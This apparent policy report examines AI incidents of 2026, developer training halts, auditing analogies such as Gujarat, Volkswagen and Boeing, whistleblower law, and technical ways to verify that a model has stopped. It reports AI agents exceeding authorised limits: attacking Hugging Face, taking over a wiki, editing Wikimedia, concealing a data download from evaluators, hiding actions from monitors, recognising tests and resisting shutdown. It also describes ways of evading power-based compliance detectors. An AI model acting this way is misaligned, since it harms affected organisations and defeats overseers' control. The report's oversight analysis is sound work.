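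In both the Medicare and the Anthropic cases, most of the delay came before the company knew anything. A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware cannot reduce that delay, however short the deadline is. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European Union's code for general-purpose models allows only five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the five days also start when the provider becomes aware of it.

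### What developers stopped, and for how long

After July, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work without an order from any agency.

| Halt | What stopped | How long | Who checked | Resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it | From 25 July | OpenAI, with outside advisers on the incident | OpenAI decides case by case |
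| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI; outsiders had not verified some related fixes | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Open-ended | OpenAI's internal tests | Still shelved in early October |
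| Anthropic, from July | Cybersecurity evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic | A temporary halt; restart dates unclear |

The July shutdown shows how hard it can be to find every running copy of a model. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model's family had stopped and that its weights were locked down. On 29 July they found another version still in light use and shut that down too. If an agency had ordered the shutdown, OpenAI could have confirmed in good faith on 23 July that it had complied, and the confirmation would have been wrong for six days. Anthropic took less than five hours to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but it only had to close a public service. Experimental models can exist in many versions spread across a company's research computers.

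The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August covered reinforcement learning for models intended for release. *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published in September, says the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI seems to have kept selling its existing products during both halts.

The September pause was broader. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to restrict internet access and have teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found several, including previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them before restarting on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind the pause to 2 September, but OpenAI dated it to 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause ending on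 1 October.

OpenAI decided for itself that its repairs were good enough to resume training. It disclosed the restart 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research had published an earlier pilot review, which found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its public products, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

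Little is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the report is accurate, OpenAI gave up expected revenue because of a safety test. But a company that shelves a release can still train the model or use it internally.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations before it had confirmed any breach. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic planned to have METR review the incidents, which is not the same as verifying that the work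 had stopped.

### Two readings of the halts

Read favourably, the incidents suggest that developers stop when something alarms them. OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models for 11 days without an order from any agency, and lost time to competitors that kept training. It also reacted more strongly as the year went on. In June its staff let a test continue after agents had turned an internal service into a route through the network. In September the company stopped nearly all comparable work after one agent briefly connected to the internet.

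The unfavourable reading is that developers stop late and on their own terms. OpenAI halted the research model only after the victim had cut off access and publicly disclosed the attack. Each company chose what to stop and decided when it was safe to restart. The Next Web reports that by September 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. This pressure gave OpenAI good reason to appear careful, so its behaviour in September may not predict what it would do without outside scrutiny.

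Both readings fit the dates because they describe different stages. Senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped research work within hours or days of accepting that something had gone seriously wrong. The long delays came earlier, when nobody was looking or the people who had noticed did not think the problem was serious enough. A stop order would have been useful on 27 June, but nobody outside OpenAI knew enough to ask for one.

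These halts are weaker evidence about whether a company would obey an unwelcome order. The companies agreed with the reasons for the halts and could end them at any time. As far as the accounts show, none of the halts took a product away from customers. An agency's order might last longer, apply to a model that earns billions of dollars and rest on evidence that the company disputes, as Anthropic disputed the evidence against Fable 5.

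### The incidents missing from the record

The first table lists only the five best-documented cases. By 26 September, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had said the review could take months. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case it had found so far.

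The US government is among those affected. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that OpenAI confirmed unauthorised access to websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department, which includes the body that tests OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's public page of incidents is much shorter than its list of notices, though the two totals are not directly comparable because one incident can affect several organisations. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată* (2026) counts 19 cases on the page, most of them from May or June but identified or published months later. OpenAI had just added four cases, all from June, and had discovered three of them only in August or September. In one, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators. In another,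 a model got past a block on a government website, and the automated grader that checked its answers did not consistently flag the intrusion.

Outsiders found some incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The posts did little obvious damage, and The Next Web points out that they fit none of the categories that developers must report under the European code. The AI Kill Switch Act's broad definition of lost control might cover them, unless OpenAI could call the agents' activity structured testing.

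The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked whether OpenAI's agents had reached its systems too and found that they had. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the agents made unauthorised test edits, which readers never saw, and sent millions of automated queries that may have contributed to an outage in May. Wikimedia has engineers who can trace such traffic, but a small company with the same problem might restart its server without finding the cause.

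OpenAI has the longest list of known incidents partly because it has searched its records widely. A developer with no known incidents may have better controls, or it may never have searched for incidents. Anthropic would have seemed to have a clean record until 23 July.

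## What other industries show about auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers

Most outsiders who check AI developers do so with the developer's consent, and many rely on records it supplies. Other industries have worked this way for decades. The best evidence on how well it works comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers changed pollution auditors' incentives at random and had the auditors' readings independently checked.

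### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution control board. On paper, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report.

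Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the market had undermined these rules. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Strict auditors also risked losing clients to lenient ones.

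Working with the board, the researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
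- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The researchers also ordered back-checks at some factories still under the old rules, to test the accuracy of ordinary audits. Auditors there reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings, and the new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

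Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more violations where the new rules applied and the factory no longer hired them, so the improvement came from the same firms behaving differently rather than from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better information seems to have changed behaviour mainly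 where owners expected the regulator to act on it.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Over a longer period, auditors and back-checkers might have started to collude. Each year, about 30% of the factories under the new rules submitted no audit report, roughly as many as under the old rules.

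### How the AI audit schemes of 2026 compare

| | Ordinary audit in Gujarat | Reformed audit in Gujarat | AI schemes of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | The developer, or the developer and evaluator by agreement |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Varies: Anthropic pays Accenture, while Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI |
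| Who checks the auditor's work | The board, in theory | A second team, on a random 20% of readings | No known equivalent |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year | No known equivalent |
| Who gets the report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | Usually the company and the public; an agency too under the proposed FRONTIER Act |

An evaluator that refuses payment, as Transluce does, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But it still needs access, and a developer it embarrasses may not invite it back. Every AI developer in the current voluntary schemes can replace an auditor it dislikes, which factories in the Gujarat experiment could not do. The White House accord is closest to the old Gujarat system because each company hires its own auditors.

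The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. It would be an improvement because an agency would receive the reports. But a licence is not enough, since Gujarat's auditors were all licensed.

Back-checks would be the easiest feature to copy. CAISI, for example, could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model. Even an auditor chosen by the developer would have more reason to report an unwelcome result if it knew its tests might be repeated.

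### Volkswagen and tests that a product can recognise

An honest auditor can still get a false result if the company controls the thing being measured. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected laboratory tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully only during tests, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed.

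Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found higher emissions when they fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads, and they published their results in 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

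A carmaker cannot stop someone from buying a car and measuring its exhaust. An AI developer has more control, because a hosted model stays on its servers. It could give testers a different version from the one customers use, or apply stricter safeguards to accounts it recognised as theirs. In a milder case in April 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public chatbot ranking and released a different version for download. Meta had labelled the ranked version experimental, but the ranking's organisers said Meta should have made this clearer. Testers can guard against such substitutions by using ordinary customer accounts, as Ofcom plans to do with Grok, but this does not work for internal models, which have no customers.

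Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at its developer intending it. Evaluators could therefore get misleading results even when the developer cooperates fully.

### Boeing and certification by the maker

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays and manages them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported possible undue pressure, according to a later House committee investigation.

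While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down on the signal of a single sensor. It later extended the software to more stages of flight and made it more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of this extension. Bad sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

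The FAA delegated this work for the sensible reason that the people who build a complicated machine usually understand it best. For the same reason, an agency overseeing AI would have to rely on developers' engineers for much of its information. The agency might then keep relying on an assessment after the product had changed. Boeing altered one system over several years, whereas an AI developer may change a model's safeguards within days of release. Requiring developers to report significant changes would help, but they would still decide which changes were significant.

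### Nuclear inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. These resident inspectors can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice, and they read maintenance records and watch routine work. They can stay at one site for at most seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the operator. A plant needs an NRC licence to run, and the commission can order an immediate shutdown.

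METR's team at Anthropic has a similar presence, but it works there by agreement and has no power to stop anything. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff learned from an alert that agents were misusing the company's network, but they let a test continue. A resident inspector who saw that alert could have called an agency that afternoon, and the agency could have ordered a halt if the law allowed it.

Resident inspectors also miss things. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The NRC had inspectors on site but learned of the problem from a tip. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

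At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were working on site. The NRC had the power to close the plant, and its staff drafted a shutdown order in late 2001 because they suspected cracks in the lid's fittings, but the commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers found the hole the following month. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the commission had delayed partly to spare the owner expense. The owner later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the commission.

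### What whistleblowers can reveal

An employee also helped end Volkswagen's deception. According to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty, he told California officials in August 2015, against his managers' instructions, that the cars behaved differently during tests.

Auditors can examine only the systems and records they know about. An employee might reveal that a model exists, that managers decided not to report an incident, or that researchers were still using a model after the company told DHS it had shut it down.

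A few willing employees could greatly increase the chance of discovery. The invented company that faced a $600 million shutdown if it reported an incident gained by staying silent unless the chance of discovery was above 46%. If ten employees knew of the incident and each had an independent 6% chance of telling an agency, the chance that at least one would do so would be 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰). If only three knew, it would be 17%, so the company would have a reason to limit who knew. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent, because one well-publicised dismissal could discourage all ten.

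Speaking out can also be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

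California's SB 53 was written partly to address this. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law protects warnings about a danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. An engineer outside the safety teams who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

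### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with three Democrats and two other Republicans. A House bill with the same name, H.R. 3460, is also before Congress. The U.S. Senate text would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of the following:

- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
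- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the report was true. An OpenAI employee who had warned CISA in June that agents were reaching the internet would have had a plausible claim under this wording. Under SB 53, the same employee would probably have had to argue that the danger was catastrophic.

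A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the worker, pay double the lost wages with interest, and cover other losses and legal costs. The worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights, so a confidentiality agreement or a clause requiring private arbitration would not block a claim.

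The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who have the authority to act. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators, even though embedded evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk. It therefore probably would not have protected the two OpenAI employees who believed the company had fired them over how they communicated with evaluators.

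The bill also offers whistleblowers no reward, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, pays people who expose securities fraud between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases above $1 million. At those rates, a whistleblower whose tip led to the maximum $28 million fine for reporting the Medicare breach late would have received between $2.8 million and $8.4 million, more than Kokotajlo put at risk.

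Neither bill had become law by early November 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups had urged the Senate health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction, to back the Senate version. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500 reports that in late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. H.R. 3460 was still in committee in late November. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

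### Proposals for independent AI audits

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It argues that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", in the words of Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a nonprofit think tank that wants outside audits of frontier AI to become effective and universal. AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. These donations suggest that some insiders want more scrutiny, but since AVERI advocates independent audits, it will have to show that such donors do not influence it.

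AVERI sets out its main proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with co-authors from dozens of organisations. The paper defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to non-public information. Audits would cover the company's public products, its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper proposes four assurance levels, from the lowest, AAL-1, which is an audit of limited duration, to the highest, AAL-4, which involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

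*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally. That baseline is realistic for such a new field, but it would give little protection against a developer that behaved like Volkswagen. An agency checking whether a company had secretly restarted a model would need assurance much closer to AAL-4.

Some politicians and developers also favour compulsory checks. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would have required audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing. The Decoder suggests that, without a legal requirement, business customers and insurers could demand audits. An insurer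 that has to pay for accidents has more reason than the developer to want an accurate report, although it has no financial stake in losses above the most it could have to pay.

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty applies to companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. If a permanent team of six evaluators cost $6 million a year, that would be less than 0.2% of their AI spending. A delayed release could cost far more, and $6 million would be a much greater burden for a small company. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

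Protecting secrets is a more serious problem. An evaluator with broad access could leak a training method worth billions of dollars or make the model weights easier to steal. If auditors are assigned at random, a developer could also get one that works for its main rival. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors handle sensitive information under legal duties and penalties, and AI auditors could do the same. These risks justify strict rules on who can see which information and where, but they do not justify letting the company withhold whatever it likes.

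The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem to solve. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, which made random assignment practical. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and developers often want to hire the people who can find faults in a frontier model. If Congress required audits before there were enough independent evaluators, companies would probably turn to large consulting firms that have less experience with AI and have other business to protect.

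### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gujarat's back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets and compared the results with a legal limit. AI has few such limits. Two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous, as Anthropic and the government disagreed about Fable 5. A back-check could show that an auditor had invented its results, but not always that its judgement was wrong. That would also make it difficult to pay auditors for accuracy.

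Unlike American carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators, American AI developers can also sell or operate their products without official approval. Volkswagen confessed when regulators were about to withhold certification. With no approval to withhold, a US agency that suspected an AI developer of deceiving it would have to prove its case or find another law to use. Physical plants are also easier to supervise than AI systems, which can be copied to another location overnight.

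AI should be easier to audit than a factory in one respect. Nobody can go back and measure what a factory released last March, but an auditor can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model or search old records for signs of trouble. Anthropic found its three breaches that way in July. But this works only if the company has kept its records, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not require before a stop order.

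## Technical means of stopping a model and proving that it has stopped

A developer that wants to obey a stop order still has to find and switch off every copy of the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says this is relatively straightforward if all the copies are in data centres. It becomes harder as more organisations hold copies. Proving to an outsider that the model is off is harder still, because most methods that do not rely on the developer's word are unfinished.

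### Where a model may be running

A widely used model often runs in several places at once, and different people control them.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Hours or less for a public service | Weights and backup copies |
| Rented cloud servers | Developer or cloud company | Hours or less, if the cloud company acts | Copies stored there or with other providers |
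| Customer's own machines | Customer | As fast as the customer acts | The installed copy, unless the customer deletes it |
| Internal research | Developer | Days, if copies are scattered | Unfinished versions and models derived from it |
| Published weights | Each person who runs a copy | No general halt is possible | Every downloaded copy |

A developer can stop a model on its own servers by refusing customers' requests or by shutting down the programs that run it. Refusing requests is quicker, but it leaves the model loaded and available to staff. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, looked for documented procedures to limit access, suspend a customer, retire a version and close the whole service in a catastrophe. It found that four AI vendors offered parts of this. It rated such controls as ready to use against customers who misuse a model, but much weaker against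 someone who can retrain it.

When a developer rents its servers, the cloud company can also stop a model by disconnecting the machines or turning them off, without the developer's help. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business took the social network Parler offline about a day after giving notice, and Parler needed roughly a month to return with another host. A large AI developer would find it harder to move, because few companies can supply tens of thousands of AI chips at short notice, but many developers already rent from more than one provider.

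A cloud company knows which machines a customer rents but usually not which model runs on each. To be sure of stopping one model, it might have to suspend the customer's whole account, which would also stop models that the order did not cover. An agency would also need legal authority over the cloud company, since an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would normally bind only the developer.

Customers who use a model through the developer's servers lose access as soon as the service ends. But some organisations with sensitive data install a copy on their own machines, possibly with no internet connection. The developer can tell these customers to stop using the model, but it may have no technical means of enforcing this.

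Copies made during internal research are the most scattered. Staff save unfinished versions during training, adapt a model for particular tasks and train smaller models on its answers. In July, OpenAI overlooked one version of its halted research model for six days. An up-to-date inventory of every copy and derived model would make such mistakes less likely. To compile it, the developer and the agency would also have to agree on how different a derived model must be before the order no longer covers it.

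Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same. Cloud companies could refuse to run the model, which would stop many large-scale users, but people with their own hardware could keep running it.

Switching off a model does not undo what it has already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI process may involve several systems and organisations, or may have produced results that people have already acted on. For instance, an ordinary program that an agent had installed on a customer's server would keep running after the agent stopped. In some experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the shutdown mechanism should be somewhere the model cannot change it.

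### Services that depend on the model

If a hospital or power company has built its own software around a model, an order that stops the model could stop that software too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that no deployment should create dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown or a safe return to an earlier version. If one develops anyway, the operator would have to restore its ability to shut the model down before the model could continue any safety-relevant work.

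The most obvious substitute is an earlier version of the same model. *Beyond Training* notes that OpenAI gives customers advance notice and a transition period before it retires a version, but a stop order might give them a few hours. The earlier version may perform worse or format its answers differently, so software could fail for customers who have never tried it. It may also share the fault that led to the order, especially if the developer built both versions from the same base model.

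Some functions need another kind of backup because they cannot stop while the user looks for another supplier. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of driving, which a specialised safety system would have to take over after a shutdown.

A developer could find many of these problems by withdrawing a version for an hour on an announced date and seeing which customers' systems fail. It could also keep a list of critical customers and the backups they have tested. If the developer asked for more time after a stop order, the list would help officials judge whether it was protecting a hospital or its own revenue.

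### What an outsider would have to check

Anyone with an account can see whether a public service is off. To check the rest, an outsider has to know what the developer's chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, propose that developers first declare which large groups of AI chips they have and how they use them. The verifier then has to establish three facts:

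- The declared work is what the developer says it is, and the rules allow it.
- The declared chips are not doing other work as well.
- The developer has no undeclared chips.

A developer that wants to cheat will do so where the verifier is least likely to notice. Suppose the verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, hidden work on known chips 90% of the time and a hidden data centre 20% of the time. The developer would use a hidden data centre, so the overall chance of catching it would be about 20%.

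Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all three checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure physical signals such as electric current. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. They conclude that governments could use the layers based on people with little preparation, but that a determined cheat could probably get around the technical ones until research had advanced much further.

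An order to stop one model while the developer keeps running others is especially hard to check, because the chips stay busy and the verifier has to tell one model from another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. As a last resort, an operator could turn off its chips and let inspectors confirm that the power is off. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses this option for agreements between rival states and notes that it would also end all permitted uses of the chips.

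Most of this research concerns governments that do not trust one another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the aim as demonstrating compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Its report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers five families of possible agreements and makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. A US agency checking a US company would have an easier task because it could demand records from the company's cloud providers and chip suppliers, which would have little reason to risk prosecution by lying for a customer.

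### Cloud companies' records

The easiest evidence to obtain would come from the companies that rent servers to the developer. For billing, they record which machines each customer rents, when the machines are on, and how much data the customer stores or transfers. If a developer claimed to have given up 10,000 chips, its cloud provider could check this against those records.

These records can be informative even if the provider never looks at a customer's data. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's content. But such records cannot show which of two models was running on a machine that stayed on.

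A cloud company may also have its own interests. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is one of its main cloud suppliers, so it loses money if Anthropic's products fail. Amazon's chief executive nevertheless told the government about the weakness in Fable 5 in June. Google rents chips to Anthropic while selling competing models, and might have the opposite bias. An agency could reduce both biases by asking for the original records instead of the provider's summary.

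### Power and network readings

When many chips train a model together, a data centre's electricity use rises and falls regularly, about once a second, because the chips compute and then pause to exchange results. Answering users' questions doesn't produce this pattern, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated power data to test whether a meter on a data centre's electricity supply could detect the rhythm of AI training. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases, and needed only two meter readings a second. The paper also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations.

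Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of the training runs disguised in this way. Small training experiments suggested that a disguised run would need 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result, a serious burden for a company trying to keep up with competitors. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle could cause false alarms.

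*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real hardware on a much smaller scale. A sensor on the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of electric current while the chip idled, ran a small model and trained it. Kimpson built a detector using only recordings of permitted work and set it to flag anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

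This detector is reliable only if the recordings used to calibrate it are. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second samples of permitted work. Adding 18 samples of training to that set completely hid one kind of covert training, and the verifier got no warning that the detector had stopped working. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings being made and regularly test the detector with known forbidden work.

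Both experiments looked for hidden training, but a stop order might instead forbid a developer to use a particular model to answer questions. Two models of similar size might draw power in almost the same way, and neither experiment tested whether a sensor could tell them apart. Still, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the team behind the data centre study, derives an upper bound on the amount of hidden computing consistent with a given record of power use. Kimpson notes that the bound becomes much tighter if the verifier can also repeat the declared work.

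Network traffic reveals more about the content of the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and capture all the traffic. It would record fingerprints, short codes calculated from the data that change if the data change. The developer would later supply the original questions and answers, and the verifier would check them against the fingerprints. A separate group of computers would then run the questions through the declared model to test whether it gives the same answers.

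The device would miss a model whose results never left the building, such as one improving the developer's code on local servers. Extra recorders on the network between the chips could help, but Baker and colleagues explain that engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced networking equipment to capture everything the chips exchange. The fingerprinting paper also leaves it to others to design the computers that repeat the work and to search the site for secret transmitters.

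### Repeating a sample of the declared work

Recomputation tests whether the developer used the model it claims to have used. Suppose an agency has banned Model B, and the developer says that all its chips are now running Model A. The check could work as follows:

1. The developer logs every job, including the question, the answer and the model version. It regularly gives the agency a fingerprint of the log, so that it cannot rewrite the log later without the agency noticing.
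2. The agency chooses a random sample of jobs after the developer has logged them.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats those jobs with Model A.
4. The agency compares the new answers with the logged ones. If Model B had produced some of the logged answers, many of them would not match.

The answers may not match exactly even if the developer is honest. AI chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences and occasionally a different word. Engineers can control this, but Baker and colleagues still list it among the practical problems to solve. They also warn that a dishonest developer might construct false records that pass the test. The test covers only jobs in the log, so the agency needs power readings or another method to detect work the developer left out.

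Repeating the work requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets, including its weights, code and users' data. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it on a small cluster of computers that the verifier would supply and secure, while the developer controlled what information left the cluster. In the strictest version, the verifier would learn only whether the work had passed. That would protect the developer well, but an official who saw only "fail" would not know whether the cause was cheating or a software fault.

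### Chip location and attestation

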